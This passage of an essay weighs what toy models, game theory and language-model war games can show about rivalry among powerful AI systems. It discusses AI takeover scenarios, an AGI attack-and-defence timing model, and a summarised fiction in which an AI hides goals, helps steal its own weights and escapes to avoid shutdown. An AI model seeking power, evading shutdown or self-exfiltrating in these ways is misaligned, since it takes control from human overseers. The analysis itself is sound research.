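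Another objection is that something possible in a program may be impossible in the world. Schelling's coins move freely, whereas people need money and someone willing to rent or sell to them. *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2022) argues that very simple models cannot teach us about real things unless we add information or assumptions about those things. Defenders reply that such models can still make us less confident that something is impossible or necessary.

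Both sides have a point, because the person making the original claim often supplies the extra assumptions. Someone who says that segregation requires strong prejudice may already accept that people choose where to live and care somewhat about who their neighbours are. Schelling could use those beliefs without proving them. If nobody has accepted a model's assumptions, the modeller has to find independent support for them.

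Sugden defends a more ambitious use of such models, and reads Schelling as also offering a reason to believe that mild preferences help cause segregation in real cities. The preferences cause segregation in the model, and real cities contain both, so the preferences may be a cause there too. Sugden accepts that this conclusion requires a leap, but argues that we make similar leaps between real places. If we find segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit, we expect to find it in Cleveland. Imaginary cities can support the same kind of inference if they are credible in the way that characters in a realistic novel are, as people who could exist.

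Sugden argues that a credible model has assumptions that fit together and agree with what we know about real causes. If its agents are highly rational in one situation and follow crude rules in another for no clear reason, we may suspect that the modeller chose the assumptions to get a particular result.

Credibility is a weaker guide when the subject is unfamiliar. Most people know enough about cities to notice an absurd model of one, but nobody has experienced a long struggle among AI systems more powerful than governments. A model of such a struggle may therefore seem credible mainly because it resembles familiar stories about rival states. Sugden leans towards David Hume's view that induction depends on associations the human mind finds natural, which psychology may explain but reason cannot justify.

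Pepinsky worried that an analogy could pass for an analysis in this way. A large number of runs can make the mistake more tempting because the output looks like data. But Pepinsky noted that a simulation's output reflects the theory behind its rules, so it cannot also be evidence for that theory. We can learn more about what the assumptions imply by running the simulation thousands of times, but we would still need other evidence to know whether they are true.

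### When is an example informative?

An example is more informative if people believed the claim it refutes. A run in which a large state conquers a small one doesn't refute anything people believed. But people have often blamed irrationality when groups become polarised, and Klein and colleagues cite models in which rational agents also become polarised as they decide whom to take seriously and how to change their beliefs. Those models give people who blamed irrationality a reason to reconsider.

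The assumptions that produce the result should also be credible for the subject being studied. The other assumptions can be quite unrealistic. Sugden compares such models to the fruit flies that biologists use to study evolution. Some basic evolutionary mechanisms operate in both fruit flies and humans, even though a fruit fly is not a simplified human. Real cities are not laid out like Schelling's board, but this matters little if a board of triangles or hexagons would give the same result.

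To find out which assumptions matter, a modeller has to change them and see whether the outcome still occurs. Schelling's counterexample is sound, but some preferences are too mild to produce sharp segregation, so Sugden's report that the board becomes segregated at any threshold short of complete indifference seems too strong. Suppose equal numbers of dimes and pennies start in random positions, and consider a coin with eight neighbours. If it needs at least a third of them to be like itself, it needs three, and about 14% of such coins start out discontented. Their moves can then make others discontented. If a coin needs only one neighbour like itself, just 1 in 256 starts out discontented, so very few coins move and the board stays mixed.

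Finally, we learn more if we can identify what in the model caused the outcome. The economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, which Sugden discusses alongside Schelling's, is an especially good example. Sellers know the quality of their own cars, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale. Quality is spread evenly from zero upwards, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

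At a price of P, owners sell only the cars that are worth less than P to them. The average car on sale is then worth P/2 to its owner and 1.5 times that, or 0.75P, to a buyer. Buyers won't pay P for a car worth 0.75P, and the same is true at every price up to the value of the best car, so no cars are sold. Akerlof then changed one assumption, so that sellers knew no more than buyers did, and trade took place. The difference in knowledge had therefore stopped trade in the model.

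The cause is less clear in some models of states. Cusack and Stoll's states might have survived because members defended everyone, or because members were less aggressive. A modeller could tell these explanations apart by including states that never attack but never help others.

### Two claims about AI

A small invented example is enough to refute two claims about rival AI systems, if we read them as statements about what must happen. Some people think the rivalry must end in one winner because a lead makes it easier to gain a larger one. Others think the systems will balance each other because the weaker ones will combine against the strongest.

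Suppose three rivals, A, B and C, have 40, 35 and 25 units of power. The stronger side always wins, the winners of an attack divide the loser's power in proportion to their own, and a successful defence leaves everyone's power unchanged. A is preparing to attack B, and C can help either side or stay out.

If C follows a rule based only on the current war, it joins A, because it gains 13.5 of B's units by doing so and would gain nothing by helping B. A now has 61.5 units and C has 38.5, so A conquers C next and is the only one left, which means the rivals did not balance each other.

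If C's rule accounts for one more future war, C helps B instead. Together they have 60 units against A's 40, so A cannot win. All three survive as long as their strengths stay the same, so rivalry does not have to end with one winner.

We did not need a computer for either refutation, which is some reason not to be too impressed by them. Many writers who expect a single dominant AI system call that outcome likely rather than certain, so the second result does not contradict them. The first result is more useful against someone who supports spreading powerful AI widely and assumes the systems will keep one another in check.

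The two results also differ in how well they hold up when the setup changes. When C joins A, how they divide B's power matters little, because C would be the weaker of the two remaining states unless it received at least 25 of B's 35 units. The balance is more fragile. If A's power grows 5% faster per round than that of the others, A becomes stronger than B and C combined in the ninth round. If it grows 1% faster, this takes 41 rounds. B and C could attack A before then, but if they divided A's power by the same rule, B would have about 58 units and C about 42, and B could conquer C.

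The cause is clear in this example, since changing only how far ahead C looks reverses the outcome. It is less clear whether the assumptions hold for AI systems. A capable AI system might well look further ahead than the short-sighted C, which would help preserve a balance, but it might also be able to use its lead to grow faster, which would undermine that balance.

The larger simulations also provide counterexamples, but some are better than others. Cederman's model of war sizes kept many states in existence, but Cederman had tuned it to do that, which makes it a poor counterexample to the claim that rivalry always ends in one winner. Cusack and Stoll's study is a better counterexample because its states survived more often when some of them followed a recognisable policy. Cederman's earlier grid refutes the claim that rivals always balance, but it has hundreds of small states, so it is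 a doubtful guide to a contest among a few large AI developers.

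## Do results about states carry over to rival AI systems?

Cederman's grid has many more contestants than a rivalry among AI developers would. State models also have rules for how states fight, grow and combine, and AI systems may do all of these things differently. A result about states carries over to AI systems only if the rules that produced it also hold for them, or if changing those rules would not change the result.

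| Assumption in the state models | Does it hold for AI systems? | Which way the result would move |
|---|---|---|
| Territory and distance: states mostly fight their neighbours | Fails for cyberattacks, but partly holds for data centres and power supplies | Unknown: a leader can reach every rival, but every rival can also help against the leader |
| Slow growth: a state gets much stronger mainly by taking land | Probably fails if AI systems speed up AI research | Towards one winner, if a lead grows before rivals catch up |
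| Conquest adds strength | Unknown: the winner may capture chips and customers, or may destroy them | Towards one winner if it captures them, towards several if not |
| Stable identity: each state is one actor, and a conquered state is gone | Fails, because people can copy an AI system and run it elsewhere | Towards several if the copies compete, towards one if they act together |
| Costly merging: states combine mainly through war | Unknown: AI systems might merge by agreement if they can trust the result | Towards one winner if merging is cheap |

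Distance matters less for software than for armies, but software still depends on hardware in a particular place. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A government can bomb a data centre, cut off its electricity or order its owner to close it. In the invented row of states, one state ended up ruling the rest more often when every pair could fight, but those states could not form alliances. Rival AI systems that can reach a leader from anywhere might use that ability to defend one another.

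AI systems can also be copied, which is a bigger departure from the state models. Suppose A has 12 units of power and B has 7. If A conquers B on a grid and loses nothing in the war, A has 19 units and B has none. If B's spies instead steal a copy of A's AI system, B may become almost as strong as A, while A still has its 12 units. Some state models allow limited copying, such as Turchin's, in which military technology spreads from square to square, but no state in them can copy a rival's main source of strength overnight. B would still need chips to run the stolen system, so copying would narrow A's lead most if B already had plenty of computing power.

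Copies also make it harder to count the actors. A thousand copies of one system in ten countries might pursue the same goal and so count as a single actor. If their owners retrain them for different purposes, they might become rivals, much as a state splits in two. The invented row showed that the ratio of splits to absorptions can determine whether one state usually rules, and nobody has measured that ratio for AI systems.

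### A model built for AI

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein avoided some of these problems by designing a model for AI from the start. Their Lag-Attack-Defense (LAD) model has no territory or armies. It models artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a broadly capable AI system that plans strategically and seeks power. In the simplest version, the first AGI to appear attacks the second as soon as it can, while the second tries to prepare a defence in time.

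The model has four parameters, and all of them are lengths of time:

- Lag time (LT) runs from the start of the first system's takeoff to the start of the second's.
- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment a system comes into existence until it is acting on its own and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Attack time (AT) is how long it then takes to plan and carry out an attack.
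- Defence time (DT) is how long it then takes to plan and put in place a defence.

An attack permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence in place, but a finished defence always stops an attack. Takeoff takes the same amount of time for both systems.

Suppose a second AI system starts 60 days after the first, and that for each system takeoff takes 100 days, an attack takes 20 and a defence takes 10. The first system can attack on day 120. The second completes takeoff on day 160 and has its defence ready on day 170, which is too late. If an attack took 80 days instead, it would come on day 180, and both systems would survive.

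In general, the first system can attack at TT + AT, and the second can defend itself at LT + TT + DT. There is one winner when:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it drops out:

AT < LT + DT

A takeoff of 300 days instead of 100 would delay both the attack and the defence by 200 days without changing their order. This is surprising because people who expect a single dominant AI often cite a fast takeoff as the reason.

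It depends heavily on the assumptions, however. If the second system's takeoff is longer, perhaps because its developer takes more care over safety, the extra time adds to its lag. The course of the takeoff could also matter, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge, if the systems' relative capability when they fight affects who wins. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a project takes nine months to reach a point where progress speeds up and three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then be superintelligent three months before its rival reached the point of faster progress.

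### How much depends on the numbers?

Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack and the defence will take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn beliefs about these times into a probability. There are six possible orders of length. In the four where the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, there must be one winner, because either is enough to make the second system too late.

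They imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and an attack or a defence to take days, with the defence taking about half as long as the attack. This person might assign the following probabilities:

| Order, longest first | Probability | One winner? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
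| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

The probabilities of the first four orders add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound on the probability of one winner, because there can be one winner even when the attack takes longest. For example, a 10-day attack beats a 6-day lag plus a 5-day defence, which total 11 days. But 0.90 of the 0.92 comes from the two orders in which the lag is longest, so the answer mostly reflects the person's initial belief that the lag would be long.

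A second method treats the lag time (LT), attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) as normally distributed. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the means are 15, 30 and 3, and the standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1. LT + DT − AT then has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.36. There is one winner if this quantity is above zero. Zero is 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of one winner is about 0.003.

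Changing only the mean lag gives very different answers:

| Mean lag | Probability of one winner |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 25 | 32% |
| 30 | 75% |
| 35 | 97% |

Doubling the mean lag from 15 to 30 thus makes one winner likely instead of very unlikely. The result also depends on the narrow distributions. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack were 7 and 10 instead of 3 and 3, the probability of one winner at a mean lag of 15 would be 16% instead of 0.3%. Everyone should be unsure about these times, and someone who is unsure cannot get a figure as low as 0.3% from those means.

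Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that defence will take longer than attack, and that the lag between them will be longer than attack itself takes. Part of their case comes from computer security, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. This favours the attacker when both sides have searched only a little, but defenders do better once they can find nearly every flaw.

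Better AI could favour either attackers or defenders, depending on how thorough the search for software flaws becomes. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with the same probability. If that probability is 50%, the attacker has a 99.7% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. At 99%, the attacker's chance falls to 18%, and at 99.9% to 2%.

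After a defender finds a software flaw, the fix still has to reach users. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. This suggests that delays can leave a defender exposed even after it has solved the technical problem, although a developer protecting its own data centre can install fixes faster than millions of people can update their browsers.

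### When would an AI system attack?

In the simplest LAD model, the first system always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the systems choose the action with the highest expected value. The first system attacks when its chance of success, p, satisfies:

p > (value of not attacking − value of failing) / (value of winning − value of failing)

In a hypothetical case, winning is worth 100 to an AI system, not attacking is worth 60 and failing is worth 0, so the system attacks only if it is at least 60% sure of success. If failing is worth 50 because nobody would punish the attempt, 20% is enough. Two rivalries with the same lag, attack and defence times could therefore end differently because of what happens to an attacker that fails.

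More rivals also make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to disable each one before that rival's defence is ready. If the leader has a 75% chance against each of three rivals and the results are independent, its chance of beating all three is 42%. The results might not be independent, since something that makes one attack fast could make all of them fast. A system that does not know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, because another system may already be preparing to attack.

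In the LAD model, the second system can also strike first instead of defending itself, but it is unlikely to succeed. Against a leader that is building a defence, it wins only if AT + LT < DT, because it starts late and still has to prepare its attack. With the mean values in the example above, AT + LT is 45 and DT is 3, so the attack would come too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the second system would seldom try, since the leader might attack it while it was preparing.

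But the trailing side may not have to wait for its own AI system to complete takeoff. A government that fears a rival's AI could bomb the data centre with weapons it already has. If it needs a time S from the start of the leader's takeoff, it can strike before the leader's attack when:

S < TT + AT

In this case, a slow takeoff helps the trailing side, although it makes no difference in the LAD model. With an attack time of 20 days, a takeoff of 100 days would give the government 120 days to act, while a takeoff of 10 days would give it only 30. However, an early strike would not guarantee a balance, because it might only put someone else in the lead.

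The systems might also bargain. War destroys things that both sides could have used, so there is usually a way to divide the resources that both would prefer to fighting. Suppose they are competing for 100 units of resources, war would destroy 20, and the leader has a 70% chance of winning the rest. On average, the leader would get 56 units from war and the second system would get 24, so both would do better with a split of 65 to 35.

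The agreement is hard to keep. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 90% next year, war will be worth 72 units to it, and it will no longer settle for 65. War will be worth only 8 to the second system, which might then have to accept almost any offer. If the second system foresees this, it may prefer to fight now for an expected 24. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can make an early strike attractive to the weaker side.

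Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AI systems do not bargain, partly for this reason. They also follow the political scientist James Fearon in noting that rivals have reasons to mislead each other about their strength. They accept that several powers would be more likely to survive if large gains from trade gave the leader a reason to keep its word.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same theory to conflict between AI and people. He argues that bargaining is especially likely to fail there, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and people cannot easily tell how AI systems reach their decisions. Rival AI systems could also have trouble measuring each other's capabilities. But they might be better than people at inspecting one another, in which case they would avoid some of the wars that states fight.

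### The case for many AIs

Other arguments about AI rivalry use no formal model, but they often share premises with the simulations. One case for expecting many AIs starts from the speed at which a lead can grow. Suppose all developers' capabilities double at the same rate, with a doubling time d, and the leader is ahead by a time L. The leader is then stronger than the next developer by a factor of:

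2^(L/d)

A two-month lead makes the leader 1.26 times as capable as its rival if capabilities double every six months, 4 times if they double every month, and about 400 times if they double every week. Growth alone therefore produces a single winner in a close race only if improvement is extremely fast. The time it takes to train a new model or to build chips and power plants is one reason to expect slower improvement. If each improvement also makes the next one harder, the gap may shrink.

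A leader that can beat any one rival may be unable to beat all of them together. If capability is a good measure of power and adds up across allies, the leader is stronger than n equal rivals combined only when 2^(L/d) is greater than n, where L is the leader's lead in time and d is the time capability takes to double. Against three equal rivals, its lead must exceed about 1.6 doubling times. Players of strategy games such as *Civilization* often join forces against whoever is ahead until the game settles into two evenly matched blocs. But coalitions are easy to form in games because players can talk instantly and mostly care only about winning.

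This argument, like the state models, depends on two premises: strength adds up, so the larger side wins, and the weaker actors look far enough ahead to help one another. In the invented contest with 40, 35 and 25 units, the balance collapsed when the weakest rival considered only the current war. The argument also depends on the coalition having time to form. In the LAD model, the rivals' combined strength is irrelevant if the leader attacks before any of them has a defence ready.

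Researchers also disagree about whether a balance can survive one actor pulling ahead. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* considers a period in which AI rapidly changes the relative power of nations. It argues that several groups are unlikely to hold a decisive strategic advantage one after another, since the first to have one would use it to secure lasting influence. In the cyberspace model by Brizhinev and colleagues, hegemons do fall to challengers. But the states in that model meet only in pairs, so a hegemon cannot act against all its potential challengers at once. If an AI system could do that, the model's long succession of hegemons would be a poor guide to rivalry among AI systems.

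### A scenario with several superhuman AIs

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) offers a very different kind of evidence, a detailed fictional account of a close race. At the start of 2027 in the scenario, the American company OpenBrain leads two domestic competitors by one month and the Chinese company DeepCent by more than six months. China catches up partly by stealing one of OpenBrain's models.

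OpenBrain's later model, Agent-4, has goals that conflict with those of its developers. It expects them to shut it down, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal a copy. In China, the copy and DeepCent's model, Deep-1, join in something like a corporate merger. Neither can safely leave because each needs the other. The US president then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and the government has most of the company's computing power sold to a competitor, Elaris Labs. Agent-4 escapes and publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. More than a dozen countries start using the model.

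In December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates to slow American progress. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, so they offer Elaris's AI a deal. Under the deal, the three AIs will design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce an arms control treaty and a secret division of outer space. The Chinese AI will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and the Elaris AI and its human allies the rest. Factories need most of a year to make enough special chips to run Consensus-1, so for the first few months governments enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

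Several steps in this story could not happen on the grids. A beaten system survives as copies, two rivals merge without a war, and a government takes computing power from the leading company and gives it to another. Bremer and Mihalka's hexagonal grid has no authority above the states that could make such a transfer. The ending is also hard to classify as hegemony or multipolarity, because three AIs keep separate shares of the future while a fourth, which they built together, can enforce the division.

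Like the state models, the scenario assumes that material resources decide much of the outcome. Agent-4 is better at hacking than its American rival, but the United States has far more computing power and regains its lead. The scenario also assumes that weaker actors will combine against a stronger one. The AIs face a commitment problem as serious as the one in the bargaining example, and they solve it by creating an enforcer, much as people accept a government that can punish their neighbours.

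The scenario is about as weak a guide to probabilities as a single run of a simulation. Its main author tried other endings and thought the deal could easily have collapsed into a world war, but chose the ending in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to work out. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's advisers, found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic. The scenario is more useful for showing what a simulation would need to include, such as theft, copying and action by governments.

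### Does a balance need strong defences?

Many people think a world of several powers can last only if attacking is not worthwhile. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that the offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If AI gives attackers a large advantage of this kind, each system may expect to lose if it waits, and even a system that does not want to dominate may attack first.

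Strong defences are only one way to make an attack a bad choice. Others are to make it likely that someone will detect the attack, to punish attackers, and to make peaceful cooperation valuable. Suppose an undetected attack gains 10 units and a detected one costs 30. With a probability q of detection, an attack pays on average only if:

10(1 − q) > 30q

That is true only when q is below 25%. Large attacks may also be easier to detect because they involve more people and leave more traces. Such a world could be stable without a hegemon to enforce the rules if enough members were willing to punish attackers.

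Deterrence may fail among rival AI systems because an attack may leave nobody able to punish the attacker. In the example, deterrence works because the attacker expects to lose 30 units if others discover the attack. If it expected to lose nothing, even certain detection wouldn't stop it. A superintelligent system might also invent weapons that nobody knows how to detect, or build up its forces underground or in space.

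The LAD model supports the idea that strong defences protect a balance, since a shorter defence time either makes a single winner less likely or leaves the likelihood unchanged. Cederman's grid gave the opposite result, but its empires grow through many wars among hundreds of small states. The LAD model has two rivals and one decisive attack, and a contest among a few leading developers is closer to it in this respect.

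### How far apart are the leading developers?

Both the LAD model and the argument from growth depend on how far ahead the leader is. The best public measure is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

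*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 on the index, and Google's best scored 166. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. A new OpenAI model soon joined it at the top, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

The gaps are larger further down the ranking. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. It also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At that rate of 2 points a month, Google's 3-point gap in October equaled about six weeks.

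These figures are good evidence that no developer has had a long lead in publicly released models since GPT-4. They are much weaker evidence about lag as the LAD model defines it. A model can lose the top spot to its own developer's next model, so seven weeks at the top does not mean that a rival needed seven weeks to catch up.

Estimates of the gap also depend on how researchers calculate it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that developers release models at intervals, so a trailing model rarely matches an earlier leader's score exactly. Suppose the leader's models score 150 in January and 160 in July, and a rival's model scores 155 in September. The rival is eight months behind if we count from the January model, two if we count from the July model, and five if we draw a straight line between them, which puts the leader at 155 in April.

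A single score can also hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the closed ones in cybersecurity, which matters more for an attack. Because no developer leads in every field, AI systems might be unsure which of them is the leader, and in the LAD model that uncertainty makes attacks less likely.

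The index also leaves out models that developers have not released. In November 2026, the website Globaia summarised an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. According to the summary, METR's estimate of the company's progress was higher than Anthropic's own published figure, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models. A developer and its rivals could all be further ahead than their public models suggest.

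The same lag in months can also mean different gaps in ability at different times. Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. A two-month lag therefore covers almost twice as many points as it used to. If AI research speeds up further, the gap in ability between developers could grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

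Even a perfect measure of lag would settle the LAD model's answer only for some attack times. Suppose that a defence takes 30 days and that the lag has fallen from 365 days to 49. With the longer lag, the first system is the only winner if an attack takes less than 395 days, and otherwise both systems survive. With the shorter lag, that threshold falls to 79 days. The shorter lag therefore changes the outcome only if an attack takes between 79 and 395 days.

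## Would simulations with language models or human players be better evidence?

In the LAD model and the state-system simulations, a modeller writes rules for what each rival does. Researchers can instead leave the decisions to language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) or to people who play the leaders of states and companies. Both kinds of player can bluff, bargain and react to events the designer did not foresee. But the designer still has to write the rules of the simulated world, including what a side loses by attacking and what the winner gains.

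### How a language model plays a country

*War and Peace (WarAgent)*, by Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023), describes an early simulation of this kind. In its 1914 scenario, copies of a language model play eight countries. Each copy receives a written profile of its country's leadership, armed forces, resources, history, main policy and public mood. Britain's profile, for example, lists a population of 46 million and the world's strongest navy.

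A run starts with news of an assassination. Each model then picks actions from a list. It can wait, mobilise, declare war, send messages, and offer, accept or betray alliances and treaties. A second model checks that the choices make sense, so that no country accepts an alliance nobody offered. The program records who is allied or at war with whom, turns the record into a short paragraph, and adds it to the next round's instructions along with the latest messages.

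Hua and colleagues did seven runs with each of three models, and a world war broke out every time. They scored each run from 0 to 100 on how well it matched the historical record. GPT-4, the best of the three, averaged 78 for alliances, 55 for declarations of war and 92 for mobilisation. The mobilisation score is the number of countries that mobilised both in the simulation and in history, divided by the number that mobilised in either. Seven of the eight countries mobilised in 1914, so a program that always mobilised all eight would score 87.5, almost as high as GPT-4's average. And Britain declared war on Germany in only one of GPT-4's seven runs.

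In WarAgent, tripling France's army or cutting Germany's to a third in the country profiles made almost no difference, but when the researchers deleted the history of hostility between the two countries, they no longer fought each other. General instructions mattered even more. When the researchers encouraged aggressive action, war broke out in the first round, and when they advised caution, there was no war in ten rounds. Such instructions are harder to vary systematically than the setting on Cederman's grid for how much stronger an attacker must be, because there is no scale that runs from "cautious" to "aggressive".

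Hua and colleagues also replaced the assassination with an uneventful sunny day. In all three runs, the countries formed alliances and mobilised, but none declared war. The researchers concluded that a major war was bound to come eventually because small incidents are inevitable, but three runs without a war are poor support for that. WarAgent also cannot show whether many powers survive, since its list of actions does not include conquest.

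### Nuclear crises and a race between AI companies

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through a crisis. Each turn, a model assesses the situation and forecasts its opponent's next move. It then chooses a public statement of intent and a private action, which need not match. The 30 possible actions range from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides move at once. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaces an action with a more violent one and notifies only the side whose action it changed.

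Payne ran 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of its six with a deadline. If deadlines had no effect, there would be only about a 3% chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins came in deadline games. But the deadlines were tied to particular crisis stories, as Payne notes, so the stories may explain part of the difference.

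Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but chose none of them in roughly 650 decisions. The lack of concessions matters for the argument that rivals could bargain instead of fighting. The games do not show whether several powers can coexist, because each had only two players and ended with a winner.

Another simulation from 2026 models a race to AGI among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, with each company's own language model making its decisions. In each turn, which represents a year, a company can take two actions, such as buying computing power, investing money, lobbying its government or reducing a competitor's influence. The companies can also message one another. Panels of three language models check the actions and score both the companies' behaviour and the world's prosperity.

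The builders ran dozens of three-turn games. No company achieved dominance, defined as a final score at least twice the runner-up's. Prosperity scores were higher in games where the companies exchanged messages.

The lack of a dominant company is weak evidence for multipolarity, because three turns leave little time for any company to pull ahead. Investments return 10% a turn, so investing alone could increase a company's capital by at most a third over a game. The rules also cap the total amount of computing power, and no company can take over another. The builders found that the results depended heavily on how much the score rewarded resources and good behaviour. They make no claim about the long run.

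### Checking the results

Language models can make a simulation look much more realistic without making it more accurate. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations of human behaviour, including WarAgent. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed believable. Most drew their conclusions from a single run, and none did an adequate sensitivity analysis.

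Larooij and Törnberg also point out that researchers often check features of a simulation that don't determine its result. In a simulation of social media, for example, they may compare the style of the posts with that of real posts when the result depends on who responds to whom. Similarly, a model's diplomatic messages may be convincing even if its decisions about when to go to war are unrealistic.

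Changing only the format of a language model's instructions can greatly change a simulation's result. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, but if only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns 5. The researchers told both players to be strategic and maximise their payoff. When they gave GPT-5.2 these instructions as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, its rate of cooperation fell by 76 percentage points.

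The same kind of change in format produced a gap of about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who had tested only DeepSeek would have thought the format made little difference. Doing more runs with the same prompt does not solve this problem. Ye and colleagues did 30 runs with each format and got fairly precise results for both the paragraph and the list, but the two results were very different.

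Some choices mattered much less. For example, changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds had only small effects. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend testing several wordings and models, and testing more thoroughly when the claims are stronger. In Payne's tournament, each pair played six games spread over different crises, which left little room for such tests.

Models may also have memorised the history that a simulation is supposed to predict. To keep models from recognising it, Hua and colleagues replaced the countries' names with letters, but each letter was the country's real initial, and the United States kept its name. A model has a good chance of recognising 1914 from a scenario in which somebody has killed the king of Country A, whose neighbours include Countries G, S and R.

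Hua and colleagues tested for this by training GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of an invented history in which the First World War never happened. A world war still broke out in the simulation, which they took as a sign that the model was not relying on memory. However, GPT-3.5 had scored only 8 for declarations of war before this training, so it was hardly reproducing the real history even then. In a second test, they restored the real names and told the models to follow history, and all three scored 97 for alliances. Their scores in the disguised runs were much lower, so those runs were not simple recitations, but partial memories could still have influenced them.

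A language model's training data probably include many stories and forecasts about a future rivalry among AI systems, and the model may reproduce their plots, even though the data can't include the actual outcome.

It is also hard to tell why a language model made a decision. Nobody can read a decision rule from the model's billions of internal numbers. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, which is a useful record, but a model's written reasons may not be the ones that determined its action.

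The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that advances in language models are easing two old problems of simulation, the difficulty of checking realism and the amount of computing required. Players who communicate in ordinary language are easier to compare with people, but Larooij and Törnberg thought that language models had made both problems worse, and a simulation that uses them does need far more computing than one with simple rules.

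### If the real rivals are AI systems

Most of these studies use language models as substitutes for people. If future AI systems make the decisions themselves, today's models may be early versions of the real rivals, and their differences from people could be informative rather than errors. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared people with leading models in simplified AI development races and found that people varied more, while the models followed extreme policies. Both results make it harder to use models to predict what a president would do, but they may help predict what an AI system would do in the president's place.

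Payne argues that researchers should calibrate such simulations against known patterns of human reasoning. That makes sense if people will be in charge, but it could make the simulations less accurate if AI systems will be in charge instead.

There is some evidence that a developer's models behave consistently over time. In an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, Payne and a colleague found that Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. Payne saw striking parallels between these patterns and the newer models' behaviour during the nuclear crises.

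But GPT-5.2 lost most of its restraint when it faced a deadline, and a change in format was enough to stop it cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. So besides knowing which model will be in charge, we would need to know its instructions and situation, which nobody knows for a rivalry that has not begun.

The models in these games are also playing roles. WarAgent's standard instructions describe a virtual war game in which each model should improve its country's chances of winning and surviving. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable, and Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a useful tool. An AI system that had escaped human control would pursue its own goals, with real consequences, and might act quite differently. It would probably also be more capable than today's models and might plan further ahead.

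Even with a perfect copy of a future AI system as a player, a simulation could not show how the physical contest would go, because the designer would still have to choose how long an attack and a defence take, as in the LAD model.

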